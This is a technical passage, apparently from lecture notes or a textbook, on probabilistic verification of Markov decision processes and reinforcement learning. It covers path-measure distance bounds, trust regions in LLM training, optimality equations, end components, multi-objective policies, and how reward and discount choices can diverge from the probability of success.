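For language models, an action is usually the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and one response may contain thousands of tokens. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how training samples a batch of responses from one policy and reuses it for several updates, while the policy being trained moves away from the one that produced the data. Common training methods avoid the full product of ratios by using each token's ratio separately and ignoring the ratios of later tokens. This reduces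 the noise but introduces an error that is small only if the two policies remain close.

### How far apart two path measures can be

The total variation distance between two probability measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For two distributions over actions, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

If the action distributions of two policies are at most ε apart after every history, we can bound the distance between their path measures by running both policies with shared random numbers. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses this argument to prove a bound on rewards.

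After a shared history, we draw the two actions jointly so that each has the right distribution and they agree with probability at least 1 − ε. This is possible because the distributions overlap by at least that much. If the actions agree, we use the same random draw for the next state, so the runs stay identical. The probability that they are still identical after T steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. Identical runs are either both in an event or both outside it, so for every event E that T steps determine,

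|Pr^π(E) − Pr^σ(E)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 0.63. Some pairs of policies reach it exactly. For example, if one policy never presses a certain button and the other presses it with probability 0.01 at each step, their probabilities of pressing it within 100 steps are 0 and 0.63.

In the running example, one policy always plays safe and another plays safe with probability 0.99. If d is the probability that the two runs ever choose different actions, then d = 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.6 · d, so d ≈ 0.025. The probability of any event differs by at most d between the policies. This bound is small even without a deadline, because most runs end before their actions differ. The probability that the system takes the risk at some point differs by exactly d. The probability of success differs by only 0.006, because taking the risk lowers it by 0.25.

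Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, point out that such a bound can save work in model checking. If we know that "always safe" succeeds with probability 0.75, we know that the second policy succeeds with probability between 0.725 and 0.775, without solving its equations.

Exact equalities between probabilities are more fragile. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, consider an observer who sees only a label on each state. Two starting states are equivalent if they give every event about labels the same probability, but a tiny change in the transition probabilities can make them no longer equivalent. When each action leads to a single known state, changing those probabilities amounts to changing a memoryless policy. Fatmi and colleagues prove that if two starting states remain equivalent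 under all sufficiently small changes that add no new transitions, they remain equivalent under all changes that add no new transitions, however large. Their algorithm finds such pairs in polynomial time.

The coupling bound is often too loose when both policies use the same actions with slightly different probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives another bound. At a history h, the divergence is the average of log(μ(a | h)/π(a | h)) over actions a chosen by μ. The logarithm turns the likelihood ratio into a sum, so the divergences of the steps add up. If each is at most δ, the divergence over T steps is at most Tδ. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is therefore at most √(Tδ/2).

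For example, let μ choose left with probability 0.5 and π with probability 0.505. The per-step total variation distance is 0.005 and the KL divergence is about 0.00005. Over 100 steps, the coupling bound is 0.39, while the KL bound is 0.05. In the button example, the coupling bound is better because its value, 0.63, is exact.

In language-model training, the policy that generates responses can differ from the policy being trained, even when the two are meant to be the same. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) explains that the generation software often uses different numerical precision from the training software. In models that route each token to a few specialised subnetworks, a small rounding difference can select a different subnetwork and sharply change the token probabilities.

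For a response of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the bound √(Tδ/2) on the difference in any event's probability is 0.45. The error from ignoring later ratios is harder to bound. The classical bound grows with T², and Li and colleagues calculate that it is 1,677 in this case, although the reward is at most 1. They derive bounds that grow more slowly, but even the tightest is 4.1 in their numerical example. To guarantee an improvement there, the gain predicted by the training objective would have to exceed 4.1, which is more than any policy could achieve.

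Mao and colleagues show that a difference at one token contributes to this bound in proportion to the number of tokens that follow. Their training method therefore limits the difference more strictly near the beginning of a response, and also limits the average difference so far. The method had the best average scores on three years of a mathematics competition, across the model sizes they tested.

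### Hazards over a long run

Let hₜ be the probability that an agent takes a forbidden action at step t, given that it has not done so before. We call this the hazard at step t. If it depends only on t, the probability of no forbidden action in T steps is (1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − h_T). The probability of at least one depends strongly on how quickly the hazard falls:

| Hazard at step t | Within 1,000 steps | Within 1,000,000 steps | Ever |
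|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.001/t | 0.75% | 1.4% | 100% |
| 0.001/t² | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |

The probability of ever taking a forbidden action is at most the sum of the hazards, which is less than 0.0017 in the last row. In the other two rows the sum is infinite. Since 1 − h ≤ e⁻ʰ, the probability of avoiding the action for T steps is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first T hazards, which tends to 0. This can happen very slowly. With a hazard of 0.001/t, it takes more than 10³⁰⁰ steps for the probability of having taken the action to reach one half.

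If the agent continues after a forbidden action, we can use the Borel–Cantelli lemmas to determine whether the action recurs finitely or infinitely many times. When the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, only finitely many of the events occur with probability 1, because the expected number of occurrences equals that sum. When the sum is infinite and the events are independent, infinitely many occur with probability 1.

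The second lemma needs independence. Suppose a developer deploys an agent that takes the forbidden action at every step with probability 0.001, and otherwise deploys one that never takes it. The probability of a forbidden action is then 0.001 at each step, as in the first row of the table. As with the operator's coin, a single toss at the start gives each step the same probability as a fresh toss at every step, but over an infinite run the probability of at least one forbidden action is 0.001 with the single toss and 1 with fresh tosses.

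The coupling argument also works when the allowed difference between two policies varies with time. If their action distributions differ by at most 0.001/t² at step t, the coupled runs stay identical forever with probability above 0.998. The probability of any event, including events about infinite behaviour, therefore differs by at most 0.17 percentage points between the two policies.

### Mutually singular path measures

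Two path measures are mutually singular if some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. For example, the event "the forbidden action eventually occurs" has probability 0 for an agent that never takes that action and probability 1 for an agent with a constant hazard of 0.001 per step, so the two agents' path measures are mutually singular.

This can also happen when the policies use the same actions. Suppose one policy chooses left with probability 0.5 at every step, forever, and the other with probability 0.505. By the law of large numbers, the long-run frequency of left is almost surely 0.5 under the first and 0.505 under the second. From a finite record we can only guess which policy produced it, and a reliable guess requires a long record. After 160,000 steps, guessing the second policy if the frequency exceeds 0.5025 and the first otherwise is right about 98% of the time.

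The Japanese mathematician Shizuo Kakutani found the general criterion for independent choices in 1948. For each step t, the affinity of the two action distributions is

Aₜ = Σₐ √(πₜ(a) · μₜ(a))

It equals 1 if the distributions are the same and is smaller if they differ. If both policies give positive probability to the same actions at every step, the path measures are either mutually singular or equivalent, meaning that the same events have probability 0 under both. As *Information divergences and likelihood ratios of Poisson processes and point patterns* (2024) puts it, "there is no middle ground". The measures are equivalent exactly when the infinite product A₁ · A₂ · A₃ · … is positive. *A characterization of mutual absolute continuity of probability measures* (2024) also gives a form of this condition.

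We can see why from the likelihood ratio ρₙ of π to μ after n steps. Under μ, the expectation of √ρₙ is A₁ · … · Aₙ. If this product tends to 0, ρₙ tends to 0 with probability 1 under μ. By the same argument with the policies exchanged, 1/ρₙ tends to 0 with probability 1 under π. The event "ρₙ tends to 0" therefore has probability 1 under μ and 0 under π.

If μ chooses left with probability 0.5 and π with probability 0.5 + dₜ, then 1 − Aₜ is about dₜ²/2. The path measures are singular exactly when the sum of dₜ² is infinite. With dₜ = 0.1/√t, the policies become increasingly similar, but their path measures are still singular. With dₜ = 0.1/t, the measures are equivalent. The coupling bound can't be used to show this equivalence, because the sum of dₜ is infinite and the bound therefore tends to 1.

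In an MDP, the choices usually depend on the history, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply directly. Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev extended it to such processes, as *Absolute continuity and singularity of two probability measures on a filtered space* (2008) recounts. Their extension replaces the fixed sum with a running total of 1 − A over the histories that a run passes through. *Countable state shifts and uniqueness of g-measures* calls this total the Hellinger process. The transition probabilities drop out here too, because they are the same under both policies.

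Suppose one policy in the running example plays safe with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.7. Almost every run visits s1 only finitely often, so the total is finite and the path measures are equivalent. If the operator restarts the task after every success and failure, the system visits s1 infinitely often, so the total is infinite and the measures are singular. When choices depend on the history, the measures can also be neither equivalent nor singular. For example, suppose failure ends the run but success leads to endless monitoring, during which the two policies differ at every step. A complete record would then identify the policy after a success but not always after a failure.

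The events that separate singular measures often cannot be expressed in the logics used in verification. Chen and Kiefer give a chain with two starting states whose path measures are singular, but any omega-regular event that is almost sure from one is almost sure from the other, because the same transitions are possible from both. For the same reason, no LTL formula is almost surely true when left has probability 0.5 and almost surely false when it has probability 0.505. The agent with a constant hazard of 0.001 is different because it can take an action that the other agent never takes. The event "the forbidden action never occurs" can be expressed in LTL, and the hazard lowers its probability from 1 to 0.

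## What are the highest and lowest probabilities any policy can achieve?

Any policy in the running example is a mixture of deterministic ones, and these succeed with probability between 0.5 ("always risk") and 0.75 ("always safe"). No policy can fall outside this range, however much it remembers or randomises. For an event E, the two ends of the range are

Pr^max(E) = sup_π Pr^π(E) and Pr^min(E) = inf_π Pr^π(E)

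where π runs over all policies. The definitions use a supremum and an infimum because some events have no best policy. Reachability and LTL events in a finite MDP always have one.

The maximum probability of success is the best that any agent could achieve. If the system must succeed with probability 0.8, which is above the maximum here, no amount of training will be enough, and the designer has to change the system. The minimum is guaranteed whatever the agent does. Here it is 0.5, so we know success is at least that likely even when we don't know the policy, as when a neural network or an unmodelled opponent makes the choices. For a bad event such as failure, the maximum provides the guarantee, and here it is also 0.5.

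To check the PCTL formula P≥0.7[F success], a model checker compares the minimum probability of reaching success with 0.7. To check an upper bound, it compares the maximum probability with that bound. The same algorithm can compute both, since Pr^min(E) = 1 − Pr^max(not E).

Trying policies one at a time can miss the extremes. Parker gives an example with two actions, one that tosses a fair coin and one that only delays the toss. Every policy that delays a fixed number of times gives tails a probability of 0.5. But the minimum is 0, because a policy can delay forever.

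### The optimality equations

Let T be a set of target states and x(s) the maximum probability of reaching T from s. Then x(s) is 1 if s is in T and 0 if no path leads from s to T. For every other state,

x(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′)

These are the first-step equations with a maximum over actions. In the running example they are x(s0) = x(s1) and x(s1) = max(0.3 + 0.6 · x(s0), 0.5). Safe is the better action, so both values solve x = 0.3 + 0.6 · x, which gives 0.75. Risk cannot be better, because both values would then be 0.5 and safe would give 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.6. With a minimum in place of the maximum, both values are 0.5.

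To prove the equations, let xₙ(s) be the highest probability of reaching T from s within n steps. An agent with n steps left should choose the action with the highest average of xₙ₋₁ over its successors, so applying the equations once to xₙ₋₁ gives xₙ. These values rise to a limit as n grows. No policy can exceed the limit, because its probability of reaching T within n steps is at most xₙ. Some policy attains each xₙ, so policies can come arbitrarily close to the limit, and the limit is therefore x. As in a Markov chain, x is the least non-negative solution.

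Forejt and colleagues run these rounds on the running example until no value changes by as much as 0.001:

| Steps allowed | Best from s0 | Best from s1 | Best action in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | risk |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | risk |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | safe |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | safe |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.66 | safe |
| … | … | … | … |
| 22 | 0.74849 | 0.74849 | safe |
| 23 | 0.74849 | 0.74909 | safe |

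The last round changes s1 by only 0.0006, so the run stops with 0.74849 for s0, although the true value is 0.75.

Each row also gives the exact answer when the number of steps is limited. With two steps left at s0, there is time for one attempt, and risk is best (0.5 against 0.3). With four steps left, the best plan is to play safe first and then take the risk if the process returns to s0, which succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.6. Always taking the risk gives 0.5, and always playing safe gives 0.48. The best policy therefore depends on the number of steps left. The best memoryless policy plays safe with probability 5/12 at every visit and reaches only 0.52.

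### Why memoryless deterministic policies suffice

Without a deadline, some memoryless deterministic policy attains the maximum probability of reaching T, and another attains the minimum.

The minimum is the easier case. A policy achieves it by choosing, in each state, an action that attains the minimum in the equations. The minimum probabilities solve this policy's first-step equations. The policy's own probabilities are the least solution of those equations, so they are no higher than the minimum. They can't be lower either, so they equal it.

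The same method can fail for the maximum. Suppose we again add the action "wait" at s0. Both "wait" and "go" lead to a state with value 0.75, so both attain the maximum at s0, but a policy that always waits never succeeds.

We can choose maximising actions that also make progress towards T if every state with x(s) > 0 has a path to T that uses only maximising actions. Suppose some states with x(s) > 0 have no such path. Let m be the largest value among them, and let W be the set of those with value m. A maximising action in W can't lead to a state that has such a path, so all its successors have values of at most m. Their average is m, so they all have value m and lie in W. A run that starts in W can therefore reach T only by taking a non-maximising action at some point, after which its chance of reaching T is at most m − δ for some fixed δ > 0. No policy could then do better than m − δ from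 W, which contradicts the definition of m.

We can therefore build a policy that takes, in each state, a maximising action that begins a shortest path of this kind. Under this policy, every state with a positive value can reach T, and the first-step equations have only one solution, x. At s0 the policy takes "go". Forejt and colleagues get the same effect during value iteration by changing a state's recorded action only when the new one is strictly better.

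Although the bounds cover every policy, including a language model that reads its whole transcript, it is enough to consider memoryless deterministic policies. A finite MDP has finitely many of these, but listing them is rarely practical. With ten actions in each of 100 states, there are 10¹⁰⁰.

### Linear programmes and policy iteration

A linear programme optimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. To find the maximum probabilities, we minimise the sum of all x(s), with x(s) fixed at 1 on T and at 0 where T is unreachable, subject to

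x(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′) for every other state s and every available action a

Any vector that meets these constraints is an upper bound, by the argument for certificates, and the maximum probabilities are the smallest such vector. In the example, the constraints are x(s0) ≥ x(s1), x(s1) ≥ 0.3 + 0.6 · x(s0) and x(s1) ≥ 0.5, and the smallest solution is x(s0) = x(s1) = 0.75.

For the minimum, we reverse the inequalities and maximise the sum. We must first find every state from which some policy avoids T forever, and fix its value at 0. Otherwise, with "wait" available, x(s0) ≤ x(s0) constrains nothing, and the programme would return 0.5 for s0 although the true minimum is 0. To find these states, we search backward from T, adding a state only if every action there has a positive probability of leading into the set found so far. The states never added get the value 0.

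Policy iteration is also exact, provided we evaluate each policy exactly. It starts with any memoryless deterministic policy, computes its probabilities, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. Suppose we start with "wait" in s0 and "safe" in s1, which gives s0 the value 0 and s1 the value 0.3. Switching to "go" and "risk" raises both values to 0.5. With these values, "safe" is worth 0.6, so we switch back to it, and both values rise to 0.75, which no further switch can improve.

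Forejt and colleagues found that linear programming did not scale to their benchmark models, which had between 166,000 and 1.9 million states. Gauss–Seidel iteration was faster than ordinary value iteration on all eight problems. It is a form of value iteration that uses each new value as soon as it is available. On one question about a consensus protocol with 166,016 states, Gauss–Seidel took 337 seconds, compared with 638 for ordinary value iteration and 533 for policy iteration, which examined 52 policies. A question about a network protocol with nearly nine times as many states took less than a second with every method, because the values settled in a few dozen rounds.

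### End components

An end component consists of a set of states and some of their actions. These actions never lead out of the set, and a run can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. The original example has only two end components, success and failure, each with the action "stay". Adding "wait" creates a third, which contains only s0 and "wait".

Parker states two facts that make end components useful. First, for every end component, some policy stays in it forever and visits all its states infinitely often with probability 1. A policy that chooses at random among the component's actions does this. Second, under every policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If a run takes an action infinitely often, then with probability 1 each of the action's possible results also occurs infinitely often, so the recurring actions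 can't lead out of the recurring states.

End components give the maximum equations false solutions. With "wait" available, the equation for s0 is

x(s0) = max(x(s0), x(s1))

and it holds whenever x(s0) is at least x(s1). Setting x(s0) = 1 and x(s1) = 0.9 solves the whole system. Interval iteration then gets stuck. Its upper bound for s0 starts at 1 and never comes down, and the bound for s1 stops at 0.9.

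The component can also have more than one state. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes two states that lead to each other. Each state's upper bound stays at 1 because the other's is 1, while the lower bound is correctly 0.5. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) calls such a result a "spurious fixpoint".

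The fix is to collapse each end component outside the target into a single state that keeps only the actions that can leave the component. If no action can leave, the state gets the value 0. In the example, collapsing removes "wait", and the upper bound for s1 falls to 0.9, then 0.84, then 0.804, approaching 0.75.

Collapsing doesn't change the maximum probability, because a policy can move between any two states in the component with probability 1. Kohlen and colleagues proved this in Isabelle. Given a best policy for the collapsed model, they build a policy for the original. Inside the component, this policy first goes to the state from which the best policy leaves, then takes the same action. Conversely, collapsing only shortens paths, so it can't lower the probability of reaching the target within any given number of steps.

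The minimum needs different treatment because a policy can avoid the target forever by staying in any end component outside it. Every state in such a component therefore has a minimum probability of 0. With "wait", the minimum probability of success falls from 0.5 to 0 at s0 and to 0.3 at s1, where the worst policy plays safe and then waits forever if the process returns to s0.

This worst case may be too pessimistic if "wait" stands for a scheduler that will eventually let the system run. Forejt and colleagues mention that we can then restrict the analysis to fair policies. If a fair policy cannot ignore "go" for ever, the task ends with probability 1 and the minimum is 0.5 again.

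Finding end components normally requires the whole model, but the algorithm in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) collapses them as it discovers them. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also covers the case where the algorithm has only limited information about the model. If a simulated run stays in one region for long enough, that region is probably an end component.

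### Events over infinite time

End components also let us maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. We pair the MDP with a deterministic Rabin automaton as before, but the product still contains choices. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component, where "accepting" is defined as it was for bottom components.

To attain the maximum, a policy reaches an accepting end component with the highest possible probability, then stays there and keeps visiting all its states. No policy can do better, because on almost every accepted path the states visited infinitely often form an accepting end component, which the path must have reached. A large end component may contain states that an accepted path can visit only finitely often, while a smaller one inside it contains none. For each acceptance pair, the algorithm therefore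 removes those states before it searches for end components.

For F risk ∧ F G success, which has probability 0.3125 under the 60/40 policy, the only accepting component is success after a risk. The maximum probability y from s1 satisfies y = max(0.5, 0.6y), so it is 0.5, which "always risk" achieves. If "wait" is available, the maximum probability of visiting s0 infinitely often is 1, since the system can stay in its waiting loop.

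The best policy is memoryless on the product, but in the original MDP it may have to remember the automaton's state. Suppose a robot in a corridor has to visit rooms A and B, and returns to the corridor after each visit. A memoryless deterministic policy makes the same choice every time, so it never visits one of the rooms. A memoryless policy that tosses a coin at each visit to the corridor reaches both with probability 1. But if the robot breaks down with probability 0.1 on each trip to a room, every repeat visit adds a risk of failure. A policy that remembers which room is left then visits both with probability 0.9² = 0.81, while the best memoryless policy does so with probability about 0.74.

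### Several requirements at once

Randomising can be necessary when one policy has to meet several bounds. Suppose an engineer wants the system to succeed with probability at least 0.65, and to take the risk in at least 40% of runs to gather data on it. "Safe once, then risk" succeeds with probability only 0.6. "Safe twice, then risk" succeeds with probability 0.66, but takes the risk in only 36% of runs. No other deterministic policy meets both bounds.

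Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, solve such problems with a linear programme whose variables y(s, a) are the expected numbers of times that the policy takes action a in state s. These numbers make up the policy's occupancy measure. In each non-final state, the expected number of entries, counting the start of the run, must equal the expected number of exits. In the example this gives

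y(go) = 1 + 0.6 · y(safe) and y(safe) + y(risk) = y(go)

so y(risk) = 1 − 0.4 · y(safe). The system can take the risk at most once, so y(risk) is also the probability that it does so. The probability of success is

0.3 · y(safe) + 0.5 · y(risk) = 0.5 + 0.1 · y(safe)

The engineer's first bound requires y(safe) ≥ 1.5 and the second requires y(safe) ≤ 1.5, so y(safe) = 1.5 and y(risk) = 0.4. We recover a policy by dividing each action's y value by the total for its state, which gives a policy that plays safe with probability 1.5/1.9 = 15/19 at every visit. The operator's single coin toss before the run would also meet both bounds.

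Etessami and colleagues prove that memoryless randomised policies always suffice when the targets are final states. Other combinations of targets can require both memory and randomisation. Suppose a robot can circle in one room for ever or move permanently to another, and we want each outcome to have positive probability. A deterministic policy produces only one of them. A memoryless policy that moves with any positive probability at each step eventually moves with probability 1. To make both outcomes possible, the robot has to choose between them at random once and remember the choice.

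*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) gives an example of a commuter who can cycle or try to catch a train during a strike. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 minutes with probability above 90%, and to take less than 27 minutes on average. No deterministic policy achieves both, but a random choice between "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does. The paper proves that for any d events, of any form, a random choice among at most d + 1 deterministic policies can match the probabilities that any given policy achieves. The same holds for the expectations of d numerical payoffs, if those expectations are finite under every policy.

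The best achievable combinations of probabilities form a Pareto curve, on which we can't raise one probability without lowering another. In an example by Etessami and colleagues, one action reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second. Another reaches only the second, with probability 0.8, and a third reaches each with probability 0.5. The curve joins the points (0.6, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.8) with line segments, and a policy can achieve the points on a segment by choosing randomly between the actions at its ends. The number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, but a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the curve to any fixed precision.

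We can also give each target a weight and maximise the weighted sum of the probabilities. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls the largest such sum the maximum weighted reachability. Each choice of weights gives a point on the curve that a deterministic policy can attain.

### How hard the problems are

| Question | Policies that suffice | Time |
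|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | memoryless deterministic | polynomial in the model |
| Reach it within k steps | deterministic with a step counter | k rounds over the model |
| Satisfy an LTL formula | deterministic with finite memory | polynomial in the model, doubly exponential in the formula |
| Meet bounds on several final targets | memoryless randomised | polynomial in the model |
| Meet bounds on several LTL formulas | randomised with finite memory | polynomial in the model, doubly exponential in the formulas |

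The polynomial bounds come from linear programming. The doubly exponential growth comes from the automata, and no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, because the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete even with a single LTL formula. Finding the largest end components takes comparatively little time. For n states and m transitions, *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) gives a time bound proportional to the smaller of n² and m^1.5.

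We can find the highest conditional probability of reaching G, given that the run reaches E, by building another MDP of about the same size in which the ordinary maximum probability of reaching G has the same value. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) notes that this takes polynomial time, but that cycles in the new MDP make it slow to solve in practice.

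In standard PCTL, we check each probability bound against all policies separately. If we instead ask whether a single policy makes a whole PCTL formula true, with every nested bound evaluated under that same policy, the problem is undecidable, as Forejt and colleagues point out. It becomes decidable if all the bounds are 0 or 1, but the policy may still need infinite memory.

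## Does a higher expected reward mean a likelier outcome?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise its expected return, usually a discounted sum of rewards. The designer often cares about an outcome, such as finishing the task, and hopes that the policy with the highest expected return also makes that outcome most likely. Whether it does depends on the rewards and the discount, and for some requirements no choice of rewards can guarantee it.

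### Returns as averages over paths

If R(ω) is the return on a path ω, the expected return of a policy π is the average of R over the path measure:

E^π[R] = ∫ R(ω) Pr^π(dω)

When R is 1 on the paths in an event E and 0 on all others, the expected value of R under π is Pr^π(E). *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained on temporal-logic requirements, defines the probability of meeting a requirement this way.

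For reachability, rewards on single steps can produce such an R. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it first enters the target and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. The rewards on a path then add up to 1 if the path reaches the target and 0 otherwise. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses this construction for targets that a run can't leave. It also uses a second construction, which gives a reward at every step inside the target and takes the long-run average. If that reward is 1, both constructions give an expected value of 0.75 for "always safe" and 0.5 for "always risk" in the running example.

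Most reward functions also include things other than success. Suppose success earns w, and we subtract the costs from the earlier example, which average 12.5 under "always safe" and 8 under "always risk". The expected returns are then 0.75w − 12.5 and 0.5w − 8, so "always safe" is better only if w is above 18. With w = 10, the returns are −5 and −3, and training would favour "always risk" even though it succeeds less often. The designer may want that, but we can't tell from the expected return alone how often the system succeeds.

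### How discounting reverses the ranking

Discounting can reverse the ranking even when success is the only thing that earns a reward. Let success earn 1 and let γ be the discount factor. An attempt takes two steps, and success on the first attempt comes at the second step, so it is worth γ. "Always risk" therefore has the value 0.5γ. The value V of "always safe" satisfies

V = 0.3γ + 0.6γ² · V, so V = 0.3γ / (1 − 0.6γ²)

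"Always risk" has the higher value when 1 − 0.6γ² > 0.6, which means that γ is below √(2/3), or about 0.816.

| Discount factor | Always safe | Always risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.450 |
| 0.99 | 0.721 | 0.495 |
| 1 (no discount) | 0.750 | 0.500 |

At 0.8, a learner that works perfectly would choose the policy that succeeds with probability 0.5 over the one that succeeds with probability 0.75.

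We can also read the discounted values as probabilities. Piunovskiy and Zhang mention that discounting is equivalent to ending the run at a random time. If the system shuts down after each step with probability 1 − γ, the discounted value is the probability that it succeeds before the shutdown. With a 20% chance of shutdown after every step, taking the risk is the better choice, but that answer doesn't apply to a system that can keep trying.

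A discount factor that ranks policies correctly by their probability of success in one model can rank them incorrectly in another. Suppose "safe" leads to success with probability 0.003, to failure with probability 0.001 and back to s0 with probability 0.996. "Always safe" still succeeds with probability 0.75, but it needs 250 attempts on average. At γ = 0.99 its value is only 0.125, compared with 0.495 for "always risk". "Always safe" has the higher value only when γ is above about 0.999.

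*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that this problem has no general solution when the rewards and the discount must be fixed without knowing the transition probabilities. In the example, one action leads straight to the target and another leads to a waiting state. If the waiting state were permanent, the rewards would have to give the direct action a higher discounted return by some margin. Now suppose that the run leaves the waiting state for the target with a tiny probability at each step, and that the direct action fails with a small probability. Waiting reaches the target with probability 1, but so late that its discounted return is almost the same as for waiting forever. The direct action therefore keeps the higher return, although it is less likely to reach the target. The proof also covers rewards that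 depend on the whole history.

### Occupancy measures

A discounted return depends on the path measure only through how often the policy takes each action in each state. The discounted occupancy measure of π records this:

ρ^π(s, a) = Σₙ γⁿ · Pr^π(Sₙ = s, Aₙ = a)

where Sₙ and Aₙ are the state and action at step n. If r(s, a) is the average reward for taking a in s, the expected return is Σ r(s, a) · ρ^π(s, a), summed over all states and actions. At γ = 0.8, "always safe" takes "safe" about 1.299 times in this discounted count, and each time earns 0.3 on average, which gives 0.390. "Always risk" takes "risk" 0.8 times and earns 0.5 each time, which gives 0.4.

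Without a discount, some of these numbers can be infinite, such as the one for "stay" in a final state. Piunovskiy and Zhang leave a final state out of the count and allow some policies to have infinite occupancy elsewhere. They prove that every finite occupancy measure that is not a mixture of others (a corner point) comes from a deterministic memoryless policy. In a finite discounted MDP, the expected return is a linear function on the convex set of occupancy measures, so it has a maximum at a corner point. Some deterministic memoryless policy is therefore always optimal in such an MDP.

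In 1966 Derman and Strauch proved a related result for policies with memory. For every policy σ, some policy that depends only on the current state and the time gives every state-action pair the same probability at every step. It chooses a in state s at step n with probability

μₙ(a | s) = Pr^σ(Aₙ = a | Sₙ = s)

If both policies give the same distribution of states at step n, the formula makes their state-action distributions equal at that step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the distributions of states at step n + 1 are equal too. By induction, the two policies have the same expected return for any reward on states and actions, discounted or not, whenever that return is defined.

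### What the frequencies leave out

In a Markov decision process with one state and two actions, left and right, one policy tosses a fair coin at the start and repeats the chosen action forever. Before the toss, the probability of left at every step is 1/2, so the formula of Derman and Strauch gives a second policy that tosses the coin again at every step. The two policies have the same expected return for any rewards on the two actions, but the probability that both actions are eventually used is 0 under the first policy and 1 under the second.

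The spread of the return also differs. If left earns 1, right earns 0 and γ is 0.9, both policies have an expected return of 5, but the return is either 10 or 0 with the single toss, while its standard deviation is only about 1.15 with fresh tosses. The long-run average reward is 0 or 1 with the single toss and almost surely 1/2 with fresh tosses. Yu also gives such averages along individual paths as a reason for working with whole path measures.

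We can reward the event itself by adding a record of which actions the agent has used so far to the state. "Both actions are eventually used" then becomes a reachability event in the larger model, and a reward of 1 for reaching it gives the two policies expected rewards of 0 and 1. A reward machine is a finite automaton that keeps such a record and determines the reward from it. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes one for a mining task, in which the agent receives 1 for bringing gold to the market, 1.1 for bringing platinum, and nothing if it completes the steps in the wrong order or steps on a trap.

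If a task ends and its only reward is an undiscounted 1, given at the end if the run met the requirement, then the expected reward equals the probability of meeting the requirement. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a deterministic automaton that reads the run and determines at the end whether it met the requirement. Requirements over infinite time need more care because there is no last step at which to give the reward.

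### Automata that suit rewards

For LTL, the usual method is to pair the MDP with an automaton for the formula, as in model checking, and attach rewards to the automaton's transitions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) traces this line of research to Sadigh et al. (2014), who used deterministic Rabin automata. For one acceptance pair (L, K), the agent earned a reward for visiting K and a penalty for visiting L.

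*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample on a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are goals, and the fourth cell is forbidden. The action "go" moves the agent along its row with probability p and along its column otherwise, and "rest" keeps it where it is. The agent must settle in either goal without ever entering the forbidden cell, and it is certain to succeed if it goes once and then rests. But each goal has its own acceptance pair, and rewards based on one pair are given for only one goal. If p = 1/2, an agent trained on these rewards leaves the other goal and tries again, risking the forbidden cell, and it reaches the rewarded goal with probability 2/3.

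Hahn and colleagues used Büchi automata instead. A Büchi automaton accepts a path if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often, so there are no pairs to choose between and no penalties. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express every omega-regular event. For example, none accepts exactly the paths that eventually stay in B forever. A nondeterministic one can do this by guessing when the final stay in B begins, but in general the right guess may depend on the future, which the agent can't see.

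Limit-deterministic Büchi automata restrict the guessing. For "eventually stay in B", such an automaton starts in a waiting state, from which it may jump once to an accepting part. After the jump it is deterministic, and it rejects the path as soon as the run leaves B. In the product with the MDP, the jump is an extra action for the agent. Jumping too early can only lower the probability of acceptance. In a finite MDP, the agent can wait until it reaches an end component inside B, where it can stay forever, without lowering that probability. The highest probability of acceptance in the product therefore equals the highest probability of the event in the original MDP. Later work calls automata with this property "good for MDPs". According to *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), the product with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton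 is still the standard approach.

### Which discount is close enough to 1?

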